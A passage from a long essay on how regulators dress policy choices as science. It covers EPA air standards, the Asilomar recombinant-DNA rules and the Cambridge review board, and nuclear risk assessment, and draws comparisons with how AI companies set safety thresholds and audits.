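The first row is plainly a policy choice. The later ones appear among experiments and in technical language, so a reader needs scientific training to know that no study settled them. They can also matter more than the first. In one assessment of the solvent perchloroethylene, experts tried two plausible answers to each of three such questions, which gave eight possible estimates of risk. The highest was 35,000 times the lowest, so each choice changed the estimate about 33-fold on average (33 × 33 × 33 ≈ 36,000). An agency could announce a strict goal of one cancer per million and then allow a much higher risk through the choices it makes within the calculation.

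### What officials and scientists gain

A charade can succeed because the policy choices are hard to spot. Wagner thought officials would want one because it was the rational course for almost everyone involved.

Some of the benefits are political. Congress tended to give agencies vague instructions and firm deadlines. Voters wanted both less regulation of business and nearly complete safety from toxic chemicals. An administrator who announced how many cancers the agency would accept to save a given number of jobs would have angered both sides. Surveys also suggested that Americans would much rather leave decisions to scientists than to the executive branch. Costle said that getting the right numbers from scientists "would ultimately lend more credibility to the decision" when he defended it to Congress.

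In *Trust in Numbers*, also from 1995, the historian Theodore Porter argued more generally that officials turn to numbers and fixed methods of calculation when they are open to attack and outsiders don't trust their judgement. A calculation protects them from charges of favouritism because it seems to leave them nothing to decide. Even an honest official who expects accusations of bias has good reason to prefer a formula.

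Wagner considered the legal incentives stronger than the political ones. American agencies must invite comments on a proposed rule and respond to them. One EPA proposal about new chemicals drew comments from 192 people and organisations, who raised 400 separate issues. Fewer people can take part when a proposal is highly technical, because few citizens' groups can afford toxicologists.

Groups that can afford experts usually argue about science too. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, campaigned against Alar, a chemical that growers used on apples. It claimed that Alar would cause 240 cancers per million children who ate average amounts of treated food. Its estimate differed from the EPA's mainly because the two made different assumptions about how potent the chemical was and how much fruit children ate. Yet both the campaigners and the industry presented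 the dispute as one about scientific facts. They had a tactical reason, because an agency can dismiss a complaint that it has the wrong priorities more easily than a charge of incompetence.

Courts added to the pressure on agencies to present policy choices as technical. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a workplace limit on benzene after the responsible agency had admitted, unusually, that nobody could calculate the cancer risk precisely. Three years later the Court held that judges must be "at [their] most deferential" when an agency makes a scientific determination at the frontiers of knowledge. An agency's lawyers could conclude from the two cases that a decision was safer in court if the agency presented it as science, and Wagner concluded that the courts had made this charade "almost obligatory". That reading of the benzene case omits that the justices who struck down the limit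 also agreed that deciding which risks are "significant" is largely a matter of policy.

People inside an agency have their own reasons to present policy choices as technical. An analyst who admits little confidence in an estimate may lose out to one who offers a firm number. A dense technical document also discourages White House economists and rival departments from interfering. Scientists gain influence over national policy without facing voters, and perhaps they also gain more money for research.

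Wagner drew here on the sociologist Thomas Gieryn, who found that scientists move the boundary between science and everything else to suit their purposes. For example, when a National Academy of Sciences panel discussed secrecy and national security, it counted useful technology as part of science to justify public funding, but left it out when it wanted to keep the government from controlling research. A scientist who calls a safety limit "a scientific question" may similarly be claiming authority over it, whether or not the description is accurate.

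Wagner went too far in saying that no rational official acting in self-interest would reveal the policy choices. The benzene regulators did reveal theirs, and the EPA called one figure in its proposed lead standard a "policy choice". Incentives make the charade likely, but they don't prove a particular official's motive.

### The 1997 air-quality standards

In July 1997 the EPA replaced Costle's ozone limit, an average of 0.12 parts per million over one hour, with an average of 0.08 over eight hours. It also set its first limits on fine particles, which are at most 2.5 micrometres across. The limits were an average of 15 micrograms per cubic metre over a year and 65 over a day. Coglianese and Marchant (2004) report in *Shifting Sands* that these standards alone were likely to cost the economy more than all other air pollution rules combined.

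Research could not identify a safe level for either pollutant, because both appear to do some harm at any concentration. The EPA's expert panel on ozone looked for a "bright line" that would make one of the limits under discussion significantly more protective than the others. Resources' *What the Science Says* reports that the panel found none and that its members called the decision purely a policy choice.

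Carol Browner, who then ran the EPA, at first said much the same. In November 1996, when the agency proposed the new limits, she said "the real question is one of judgment". A few months later she said it was "not a question of judgment" but "a question of science". She told Congress that more than 250 peer-reviewed studies supported the standards, and urged it to "listen to the science".

This change was partly a reasonable response to her opponents, who had attacked the quality of the research and waved placards telling the EPA to show them the science. The studies did support the important claim that people were still getting ill under the old limits, but evidence that a limit is too lax doesn't show where the new one should be.

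Suppose that in some region each 0.01 parts per million of ozone causes 100 deaths a year. A limit of 0.08 permits 800 deaths, a limit of 0.07 permits 700, and only a limit of zero permits none. The health evidence therefore supports lowering any limit above zero. The most obvious reason to stop is that going lower would cost too much, but the EPA could not legally give that reason. The Clean Air Act required it to set limits "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety", and courts had ruled since 1980 that this prevented it from weighing costs. If an administrator had admitted to stopping at 0.08 because 0.07 was too expensive, a court would probably have struck down the standard.

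The law told the administrator to use "judgment", so Browner could still have said which health effects she considered serious enough to prevent and how many cases she was prepared to accept. That would have been politically painful. Coglianese and Marchant estimate in *The EPA's Risky Reasoning* that hundreds, if not thousands, of people would still die each year under the new limits. It was much easier to tell Congress, as Browner did, that "we will go where the science takes us".

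The EPA's lawyers took the same approach in court. When trucking companies and others challenged the limits, a federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the agency had stated no principle for choosing one level over another. The EPA replied that the law constrained it, because it had to rely on the latest scientific knowledge, take advice from its scientific committee and follow the required procedures. It also asked the Supreme Court for the special deference that judges give to a "scientific determination". In 2001 the Court upheld the law and confirmed that the EPA could not consider costs. The appeals court accepted the agency's reasoning in 2002.

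Coglianese and Marchant were not neutral. They had filed a brief in the Supreme Court case on behalf of twenty scientists and legal scholars, and Marchant had earlier represented the trucking industry. But Browner's statements are on the public record, so readers can judge the change themselves. Her reasons are less certain. She may have wanted protection from the courts or Congress, or she may simply have been answering people who called the research worthless.

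### The reverse charade

Officials can also do the reverse and exaggerate what science cannot settle. They may disregard good evidence, or call a question open when it isn't, to make room for the policy they prefer. Conrad (2003) named this practice in *The Reverse Science Charade*, which also praised Wagner's article as one of the decade's most significant on environmental regulation. Conrad's diagnosis could still be right even though he was a lawyer for the American Chemistry Council, whose members would often benefit if regulators gave up cautious assumptions.

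An agency might assume, as a precaution, that a chemical has no safe dose. The manufacturer might then produce several studies suggesting that the chemical causes tumours only through a process that occurs in rats but not in people. If the agency answers that the science is still uncertain and keeps its strict limit, it may be sensibly careful, or it may be using uncertainty as an excuse. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because agencies seldom say in advance how much evidence would change their minds. Wagner herself came to see this as the real source of the complaints about regulators' science. In 2003 she called it the "rebuttal problem", the lack of a clear policy on when evidence is strong enough to overturn a protective assumption.

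The two charades can occur in the same decision. In the formaldehyde case, Todhunter insisted that assessing the risk was a scientific matter, then emphasized the weaknesses in the data to explain why the agency did not need to act.

An AI company claims too much for its tests when it says "the evaluations show it is safe." It may be claiming too little if it refuses to state any limit because "the science of evaluation is immature," particularly if its engineers rely on the same tests every day. Anthropic gave a similar reason, and a fairly good one, when it dropped the sixfold buffer below its thresholds.

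### Which incentives do AI companies share?

AI companies don't face most of the legal pressure that Wagner described. A company doesn't have to publish a proposed release, answer public comments or defend its reasoning to a judge who might overturn the decision. No law forbids it to mention costs, either, so it is legally freer to be candid than the EPA was in 1997. Altman could say that the world should accept "some bad things" in return for the benefits of AI. If Browner had said that the country should accept some deaths to save money, she would have put the ozone standard at risk.

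Companies have to think about lawsuits, and Florida's attorney general has already sued OpenAI. Suppose a company writes that it accepted an extra percentage point in the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack. If the attack happens, the victims' lawyers will quote that sentence. "The model was below our threshold" would be much less useful to them. Company lawyers have probably noticed the difference, but their advice is private, so this is a guess. The law also gives companies a reason to be open about risks with investors, as Anthropic's prospectus showed.

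OpenAI and Anthropic also have a financial reason to care how they sound. Both announced in June 2026 that they had filed preliminary applications to sell shares to the public, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up*. Gary Marcus, an academic and frequent critic of AI companies, said that their talk of a slowdown came across as "pre-IPO marketing". Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press analysis, quotes Harrison Rolfes of the financial data firm PitchBook, who similarly thought that the largest companies were presenting themselves as the safest bet for investors and building a "moat" against smaller competitors, "using the safety as the reason".

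The share sales are documented, but the motive is inferred from who stands to gain. Even if the inference is right, it would explain why companies warn people about AI, which is different from presenting a release decision as technical. A company that wants to impress investors might do both, by describing a frightening technology and then reporting that its tests have the danger under control. Neither Marcus nor Rolfes offers evidence that anyone planned this.

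Conrad Stosz used to lead the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency that tests models companies submit voluntarily. He told the Associated Press that the companies were not asking for more oversight from the agency, and were instead promising to write their own audit criteria and choose the auditors. Andrew Strait, who recently left Britain's AI Security Institute, added that there are no universal standards for testing whether AI systems are safe. As with Amodei's "adequate time", an auditor who works to a company's own criteria can check only whether the company met them. Stosz now works for Transluce, an evaluation lab that has tested models for several of these companies, so he knows the subject unusually well but also has an interest in how they arrange audits.

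An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. Liz Bourgeois of OpenAI pointed out that OpenAI had recently paused training of its most advanced models, and said that developing AI safely "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". These replies are evidence that the companies' concern for safety is more than talk, since a pause in training costs money, but they leave open who should decide what an auditor checks.

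Competition and regulation are the companies' best-documented motives, because the companies have stated them openly. Anthropic cited its rivals when it stopped promising to pause alone, and OpenAI wrote one of its two frameworks to satisfy regulators. Other accounts of what the companies want are guesswork, and some of them conflict. Two critics, for example, have drawn different conclusions from much the same speeches and essays, each in line with what he already feared. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, says that Anthropic exaggerates the dangers to bring in regulation that would sideline its competitors. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, says that the companies' warnings "dissipate and redirect" political pressure to act.

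Wagner had better evidence for her strongest cases. Costle gave a frank interview two years after setting the ozone limit, and Congress could question Todhunter about formaldehyde. Comparable evidence about an AI company would have to come from its internal records or from people who were present when decisions were made.

The unintentional charade requires no hidden motive, and it is probably the kind that applies most readily to AI companies. The engineer in the hypothetical company took part in one by coming to equate "below the threshold" with "safe", and an executive who has to approve a launch by Friday has little reason to object.

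## What happened when biologists set the rules for genetic engineering?

Molecular biologists in 1974 were in much the same position as AI companies are today. They had invented a powerful technique, no law specifically covered it, and they understood it better than any official. They could join DNA from two species and put the result, which they called recombinant DNA, into a living cell that would copy it. They did not know whether this was dangerous, and some said so in public and stopped part of their work.

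The worry began at Stanford University in 1972, when Paul Berg and colleagues joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in laboratory animals to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The obvious next experiment was to put the new molecule back into the bacterium. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for a research institute concerned with AI risk, recounts that Berg dropped that experiment after another scientist, Bob Pollack, objected.

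### The pause and the meeting

In July 1974, Berg and ten other leading researchers published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other could put DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, into bacteria. The letter also asked for a federal advisory committee and an international meeting.

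Every laboratory complied, according to Grace, but some scientists distrusted the motives behind the letter. In *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025), a Swiss biologist recalls a colleague's suspicion that the Americans had collected the first interesting results and now wanted everyone else to stop. Critics of AI companies voice the same suspicion when they say that talk of safety protects the market leaders.

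The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 people attended, including 52 foreign scientists from 15 countries, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers. Most of the rest were American molecular biologists. No one from the Boston chapter of Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, attended. The chapter sent an open letter instead, writing, "Decisions at this crossroad of biological research cannot be made without public participation."

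The guest list also had a technical weakness. Judging whether an altered bacterium might start an epidemic requires knowledge of infectious disease and how it spreads. Grace thinks the participants, who were more expert in the technique than in its dangers, probably lacked much of that knowledge.

The organisers had set up three working groups, on plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria exchange), animal viruses, and DNA from more complex organisms. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes their task as identifying biological hazards and gathering evidence about them. The meeting explicitly excluded the genetic engineering of people and the use of the technique for weapons.

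Nobody could have overlooked the first of these, human genetic engineering. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* points out that a medical magazine had reported in 1973 that laymen and scientists alike were discussing it. There was a practical reason to leave it out, since biologists could act on leaky laboratories immediately but could hardly settle the future of human heredity in a few days. Leaving it out was still a choice about which dangers would count, as was OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion from its list, and in 1975 the choice was made by scientists who wanted to resume their research.

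### From "should we?" to "under what conditions?"

The scientists at Asilomar agreed that most of the research should go ahead if laboratories could keep the new organisms from escaping. They relied on two kinds of barrier. *Physical containment* means equipment and building features, such as sealed cabinets and air locks. *Biological containment* means using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Experiments judged more hazardous required stronger barriers.

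The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's biomedical research, later turned the physical side of this into four levels.

| Level | Estimated hazard | What the laboratory needs |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Minimal | Ordinary good practice at an open bench |
| P2 | Low | Restricted access during experiments, and safety cabinets for work that throws a lot of droplets into the air |
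| P3 | Moderate | Controlled entry, air that flows inwards, and cabinets for all work with open vessels |
| P4 | High | A sealed building or area with air locks and showers, and treatment of its waste and exhaust air |

This scheme changed what people could usefully argue about. Before Asilomar, someone could say that biologists should not move genes between species, or that the benefits were not worth the danger. The scheme had no place for either objection. A critic could argue that an experiment belonged at P3 rather than P2, but this required expertise and meant accepting that the experiment could go ahead. Whether to do an experiment at all remained a question only for the few that the scientists considered too dangerous for any existing laboratory.

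An AI company's safety framework works similarly, with capability thresholds in place of hazard levels. Both arrangements are useful because engineers can build and test a barrier. For example, NIH reported that the safety cabinets used at the P2 and P3 containment levels could cut a worker's exposure by a factor of 10,000.

That figure measures how much the cabinets reduce the risk, but not how large the risk is. Suppose one biologist thinks an uncontained experiment has a 1 in 10 chance of causing an outbreak, and another thinks the chance is 1 in a billion. If the cabinet cuts both chances by a factor of 10,000, the first biologist's estimate falls to 1 in 100,000 and the second's to 1 in 10 trillion. They can therefore agree on how well the cabinet works and still disagree as much as before about whether the experiment is safe enough.

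### How NIH adopted the scheme

NIH's new advisory committee met in San Francisco immediately after Asilomar and proposed using the conference's recommendations until it could write more detailed ones. Many letter writers criticized its first full draft, mostly for being too lax. In December 1975 the committee compared three versions line by line and voted on each item. Two months later NIH director Donald Fredrickson put the result to a second group, which included advisers on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment. This group met in public and heard from outside witnesses. NIH (1976) announced the final guidelines on 23 June, describing them as stricter than Asilomar's.

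One experiment shows how much judgement went into matching experiments to precautions. Under the wording agreed at Asilomar, a biologist could have put a harmless segment of the monkey virus from Berg's experiment into *E. coli* with minimal precautions. Sixteen months later the same experiment required P3 or P4 containment, because the committee judged the same possible hazard more severely.

NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), a draft statement on the environmental effects of the rules, acknowledged that the data were limited and that "different conclusions could have been reached". It also said that confidence in the rules rested essentially on the judgement of scientists. NIH was far more candid than Carol Browner was in 1997, when she claimed that the ozone limit was a question of science.

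Some of the reasoning was scientific. NIH calculated that if modified bacteria made up 90% of a population but grew 10% more slowly than their natural relatives, they would fall to one in a million within 207 generations, or less than nine days at a generation an hour. The calculation depends on foreign DNA slowing a bacterium's growth. NIH thought this likely in general, but acknowledged that a gene for antibiotic resistance might do the opposite.

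Value judgements are easier to find in the statement's list of alternatives. NIH could have required all P3 work to take place in a few national centres, which it noted could be built away from cities. It listed the drawbacks as scheduling problems, less independence for investigators, and the chance that valuable research would not get done. These drawbacks are real, but they affect scientists and people who might benefit from the research, while the laboratories' neighbours would benefit from the distance.

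NIH also considered refusing to fund any recombinant DNA research. It rejected this because others would continue the work, medical progress would slow, and American biology might lose its lead. The first reason is a prediction, and resembles Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally. The last matters only to someone who cares about American leadership. NIH set out this comparison of its options two months after it issued the guidelines. It had a reasonable excuse for issuing them first, since organisms were more likely to escape while there were no rules, but it invited the public to comment on a choice it had already made.

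The guidelines applied only to research that NIH paid for, so companies could ignore them. The penalty for breaking them was loss of funding. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the advisory committee added 14 members in December 1978, including six who were not biologists, a week after revised guidelines took effect.

### The city that asked its own question

Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In February 1976 it placed a small notice in a local newspaper about a meeting on plans to "renovate" some laboratory space. The notice didn't mention recombinant DNA, and few people came to the meeting. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how the plan still became a public issue. Several Harvard biologists objected to the laboratory, scientists worried about its safety invited a city councillor to a review of the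 plans, and in June a Boston weekly ran a cover story on "Biohazards at Harvard".

The story reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had been picking fights with Harvard for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. He called two hearings. *A Controversy On Tape*, a history of the debate, dates them to 23 June and 7 July. The first took place on the day NIH issued its guidelines.

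Vellucci asked whether the experiments would be safer in a maximum-security laboratory in an unpopulated part of the country. Asking this required no knowledge of molecular biology, and the question addressed an issue that NIH's list of alternatives treated as a matter of convenience. He also asked the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health how he would feel if the laboratory were in Brookline, where the dean lived. The dean replied that he would be sympathetic to Vellucci's position.

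The scientists at Asilomar had treated the danger as something to manage inside laboratories. The Cambridge council treated it as a public health matter, like a factory that might pollute the sewers, and cities had long had legal power over such factories. The council suspended recombinant DNA work in the city (for three months according to Scheffler, six according to *A Controversy On Tape*) and set up the Cambridge Experimental Review Board.

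The board had nine members, including clerical workers, physicians, a former mayor, leaders of neighbourhood organisations and Sheldon Krimsky, an academic sympathetic to Science for the People. Over five months it cross-examined experts from both sides and then reached its own conclusion, rather like a jury. Some people now propose citizens' assemblies for AI that would work in a similar way. The members said that the research had to be safe "beyond all reasonable doubt". No experiment can prove that something is harmless, so taken literally this standard would have ruled out everything. The board evidently did not take it literally, since it let P3 research go ahead.

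The board reported in January 1977 that decisions weighing the risks and benefits should not be left to "the inner circles of the scientific establishment". It claimed an advantage over those circles because none of its members had been swayed by fear that universities would lose grants or that researchers would leave. This is plausible, but it is not obviously good for people deciding on a ban to be indifferent to its downsides.

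On the council's instructions, the board had considered only hazards to the health of Cambridge residents. It declared the "philosophical issues" raised by genetic engineering "beyond the scope of our charge". So even a board made up largely of ordinary citizens answered a question about conditions, and human genetic engineering fell outside its remit, as it had at Asilomar. The difference was in who decided how much risk was acceptable. In Cambridge, the decision fell to people who would be exposed to the risk and who could vote out the council that had set their question.

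The board wanted more protection than NIH did, and recommended extra restrictions on P3 research and health checks for laboratory staff. The city's new ordinance made the federal guidelines compulsory, banned P4 research, and created a permanent city committee to oversee the universities' safety committees. The P4 ban made it illegal in Cambridge to do a monkey virus experiment that had needed minimal precautions under Asilomar's wording and that NIH would permit at P4.

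David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had helped to organise Asilomar, complained that the city forbade work that was legal under NIH's rules. Melvin Chalfen, the city's health commissioner, was unmoved. He wrote that if researchers lacked bacteria safe enough for their experiments, that seemed like "a motivation to create them".

A court decision in the mid-1980s strengthened the cities' position. In a case about toxic chemicals, the highest court in Massachusetts held that the authority to weigh such risks belonged to a town's health officials, who did not have to state their reasons for a rule. These officials therefore lacked the legal incentive that Wagner found in federal agencies to present a policy choice as science, but they could also impose an arbitrary rule without explaining it.

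### Why companies came to want the rules

Scheffler reports that by 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had their own rules on recombinant DNA, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. Many biologists had expected local rules to drive the work away.

Biogen, the first genetic engineering company to choose a site in Cambridge, at first tried to avoid the rules. One of its founders did important experiments in a British biological warfare laboratory because he feared delays at home. When the company looked for an American site in 1980, it noted in internal documents that Cambridge was stricter than anywhere else in the country. It still preferred Cambridge because "the battle […] has been fought" there, while the situation in neighbouring towns remained uncertain. The city had accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978, and Biogen helped to revive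 it. The company accepted inspections and fees, and mainly opposed having to reapply for its permit every year.

A second company, the Genetics Institute, first tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules for genetic engineering. About 200 residents came to discuss its plans. An alderman reminded the company's scientists that the research had scared experts like them only five years earlier, and asked how they supposed the residents felt about it. The company gave up on the site, met hundreds more worried residents in Boston, and settled in Cambridge in 1982. Banks and landlords later asked the Cambridge committee for proof that a company had its permit before committing themselves.

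These documents are good evidence that strict local rules did not keep the industry out, and that some companies preferred strict rules they could plan for to no rules. They are much weaker evidence that the rules made the industry grow. Biogen's American advisers called being near MIT or Harvard "of key importance", and Cambridge had a large empty site and needed tax revenue. Biotechnology also flourished around San Francisco, where companies chose towns with lenient rules or none. A researcher would need to study a similar region without rules to separate their effect from that of the universities. Scheffler does not offer such a comparison, and does not claim that other places would follow the same path.

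The figure of ninety also doesn't clearly show that public participation succeeded. In the 1990s the Massachusetts Biotechnology Council, an industry group, encouraged towns to pass rules and offered them a model. The model gave decisions to the local board of health and left out public hearings. Many towns may therefore have adopted rules to attract the industry, which wanted them partly to keep public opposition from delaying construction. Vellucci himself changed sides. Before a vote in 1982 he told the head of the Genetics Institute, "I'm going to roast you", but privately assured him that the company was welcome.

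### Success, false alarm or exclusion?

In *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, Clark (2025) reports that Luis Campos, a historian who helped to organise the fiftieth-anniversary meeting, distinguishes three competing accounts of Asilomar. In the first, Asilomar was a model of responsible self-government; in the second, it disrupted good science for nothing; and in the third, an elite used it to escape outside control.

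The first account is well supported. Scientists paused work that could have made their careers, then accepted rules that NIH made stricter. Grace reports that Berg later considered encouraging safer laboratory practice one of the meeting's most important results. That benefit didn't depend on the original fears being right.

The fears do seem to have been exaggerated. NIH said in 1976 that it knew of no case in which the technique had created a dangerous organism, and *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) still called the risks hypothetical. NIH loosened its guidelines as evidence came in, and by 2015 they placed few limits on such research. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon changed his mind. He, Stanley Cohen and Joshua Lederberg voted against the organisers' statement at Asilomar. Caution also cost European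 governments money, since they paid for a high-containment laboratory in Heidelberg that relaxed rules soon made obsolete.

None of this shows that the pause was a mistake in 1974. The scientists had to decide before they had the evidence, and if they thought an epidemic would be thousands of times worse than a delay, even a small chance of an epidemic justified waiting. Whether ordinary recombinant bacteria were dangerous really was a technical question, and biologists who had disagreed about it mostly came to agree after doing more work.

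The safety record can't answer critics who object to the public's exclusion. According to *Trust in Science* (Guttinger, 2017), Sheila Jasanoff and colleagues object that scientists defined the risks themselves and so defined them too narrowly. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977), an essay in the magazine of Science for the People, had already argued that the research was no longer a matter for scientists' "self regulation". Although Berg defended the meeting, he supplied some of the best evidence for this view when he later wrote that researchers had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology".

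Hurlbut (2025) goes further in *Taking responsibility*, arguing that self-regulation wins the public's acquiescence for a while but in the end has produced "reactive distrust". The Somerville meeting fits this argument, since residents were asked to trust scientists who had settled the matter among themselves. But it fits the second account equally well, because the alderman was quoting the scientists' own alarm back at them. Distrust of genetic engineering also has other possible sources, such as dislike of large companies. Showing how much of it comes from Asilomar would require a comparison with a technology whose rules the public helped to write.

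NIH held open meetings and took advice from ethicists and consumer representatives before it issued its guidelines, so the exclusion was less complete than the harshest accounts suggest. But the biologists had already written the draft by then. The advisers were asked whether it struck the right balance, which is easier to say yes to than whether the work should go ahead.

### Human embryos and the limits of containment

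The subject that Asilomar had set aside came up again in 2015. A new tool, CRISPR–Cas9, had made it cheap and fairly easy to alter DNA at a chosen point, including in human embryos, whose descendants would inherit the change. A group that included Baltimore and Berg called for a halt to clinical uses until scientists understood the risks, and cited Asilomar as the precedent.

Guttinger argues that the Asilomar precedent does not fit AI. In his analysis, Asilomar succeeded because scientists first created a space from which nothing harmful could escape, then used it to find out how harmful their organisms were. Aircraft makers used the same strategy when they tested, in empty planes on the ground, whether passengers' electronic devices could disturb the controls. The strategy works only if researchers can study the danger without exposing anyone to it.

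Researchers can test embryos for one of the two main uncertainties, whether the tool cuts the DNA in the right place. A mistaken cut happens almost at once, so they can look for it in an embryo a few days old without ever implanting it. The other uncertainty is what a correct cut will do to the person. A gene may have several functions, and some may not matter until middle age. To find out, researchers would have to let the embryo grow into an adult, who would already have lived with the result. Experiments on bacteria didn't raise this problem, because nobody was concerned about harm to the bacteria themselves.

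Guttinger argues that testing on mice would not be enough. Regulators do not treat animal tests as conclusive for a new drug, and it is hard to see why they should for a heritable change. He accepts that researchers would still learn a good deal from such tests. He concludes only that a pause cannot provide the safe path its proponents promised, and he leaves open whether anyone should ever take the risk.

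Some AI harms have the same structure. A company can test in private whether a model is able to exploit a flaw in a program, as biologists could test whether a bacterium survives in a sewer. It can't test in private what years of conversation with a model will do to a country's politics, because that depends on people using it. Releasing the model to find out would make its users subjects in the experiment.

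### Asilomar again, fifty years on

In February 2025, about 300 people from 25 countries attended another meeting on biotechnology at Asilomar. Besides biologists and officials, they included social scientists, artists, representatives of indigenous organisations and a group of 60 younger participants. The organisers allowed discussion of the subjects their predecessors had excluded. The five themes included biological weapons and the combination of AI with biotechnology.

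The 2025 meeting produced 27 "entreaties", which were requests that somebody take a problem seriously. Each needed the support of only 10% of the participants, or about 30 people, and none was binding. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025*, a blog post comparing the two meetings, argues that this was a step down from 1975, when the scientists promised to do something themselves and NIH could turn the promise into a rule. The 2025 entreaties asked other people to act, so a regulator had nothing to ratify. The post also finds that the public was mainly an audience in both years.

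By that measure, the commitments AI companies signed in Seoul in 2024 are closer to the first meeting than the second, because the companies bound themselves. But NIH itself decided which experiments belonged at which level, whereas California's law lets companies set their own thresholds.

The 2025 meeting invited more kinds of people than the earlier one and achieved less, but other differences could explain that. The earlier scientists were dealing with one technique, and a single agency paid for much of the research and could withdraw its money. The 2025 meeting covered far more topics, and companies now do most of the work with recombinant DNA. The Cambridge review board also had a mixed membership, and its recommendations became law in 1977. The city council had given it one specific question to answer and had the power to enforce the answer.

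## How did nuclear power, aviation and spaceflight decide what was safe enough?

The Cambridge review board said genetic engineering had to be safe "beyond all reasonable doubt" but never put a number on that. Regulators of nuclear reactors and airliners did choose numbers. Nuclear regulators compared reactor accidents with the other dangers people live with, and aviation regulators started from how often aircraft had crashed. The American space agency, NASA, flew the space shuttle without publishing a limit on the risk to its crew. In January 1986 it launched the shuttle Challenger after managers overruled the engineers who knew its weakest part best.

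### Multiplying along a chain of failures

The accident trees that Weinberg distrusted for very rare events belong to a method that engineers call *probabilistic risk assessment*.

Suppose a reactor's main cooling pipe breaks once in every 1,000 years of operation. Emergency pumps then have to cool the fuel to keep it from melting. If it melts anyway, the building around the reactor should hold in the radioactive gas.

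| Step | Chance of this step | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| The pipe breaks | 1 in 1,000 a year | Loss of cooling water: 1 in 1,000 a year |
| The emergency pumps fail | 1 in 100 | Melted fuel: 1 in 100,000 a year |
| The building leaks | 1 in 10 | Release of radioactivity: 1 in 1,000,000 a year |

An event tree is a diagram that follows events forwards from a first failure, as this table does. A real assessment contains thousands of such chains, and the analyst adds up the likelihoods of all those that end in melted fuel.

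The 1 in 100 for the pumps comes from a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its causes. Suppose either of two pumps can cool the fuel alone, and each fails to start 1 time in 10. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail 1 time in 100. But if a single cause, such as a flood or a maintenance mistake, disables both pumps 1 time in 20, the chance of losing both is about 6% (5% + 95% × 1%). That makes melted fuel and a release of radioactivity about six times as likely.

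One such common-cause failure happened in March 1975, when a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to cables that served several safety systems. The operators kept the fuel cool by improvising with other pumps. An analyst would have underestimated the plant's risk by treating the safety systems as independent, or overestimated it by ignoring the operators' ability to improvise.

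### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, to apply the method to real reactors. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that Stephen Hanauer, an adviser to the agency, was troubled by the idea and wondered whether they dared to try it yet. The work took three years and cost about $4 million. By then a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had taken over.

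In the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. They thought most melts would kill nobody outside the plant. With 100 reactors running, they expected an accident that killed 1,000 or more people about once in a million years, and they pointed out that a meteor was equally likely to kill that many Americans.

These comparisons counted only people who would die soon after an accident. The team left out later cancers because it had no matching figures for fires and plane crashes. That is a fair reason, but leaving them out made a large difference. Weinberg gives the study's figures for its worst accident as 3,300 early deaths, followed by 1,500 cancers a year, which would total 45,000 over 30 years.

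The team said it had not judged whether the risk was acceptable and that "a broader segment of society" should decide. The NRC was less careful in its press release, which praised the study and announced that the risk from nuclear power was very low compared with other natural and man-made risks.

Seven experts chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis then spent a year reviewing the study for the NRC. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound but could not tell whether the estimated chance of a core melt was too high or too low. They were "certain that the error bands are understated" but could not say by how much. The study had too little data, used some poor statistics and did not deal adequately with common-cause failures. It also gave operators no credit for improvising, which would have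 lowered the estimated risk.

Lewis's group criticised the study's confidence without claiming that reactors were dangerous. Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, on the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that the group had no reason to think Rasmussen had overstated or understated the risk. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a rejoinder to the group's review, argued that the study's average estimate was most likely 12 times too high, but agreed that the study understated its uncertainty, with error bars 13 times too small.

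Rasmussen later argued that the core-melt figure might be wrong by about a factor of ten, so the true figure could be anywhere from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200,000. The reactor's risk could therefore be well above or well below a limit of 1 in 10,000.

The reviewers also found that people had used the study to judge whether reactor risks were acceptable, although its authors had declined to make that judgment. They blamed the executive summary in particular, because most readers read no further. Lewis thought that the summary was really a public statement that reactors were safe, and that it should not have been attached to the report.

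Hendrie (1979), the NRC's chairman, sent Congress the commission's response in January. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. It told its staff not to use the study's probabilities as the main basis for any regulatory decision, and to send out copies only with the critical review attached. It still wanted staff to use the method more widely, for instance to compare designs. This was sensible, because an analyst who makes the same error about two designs may still be right about which is safer.

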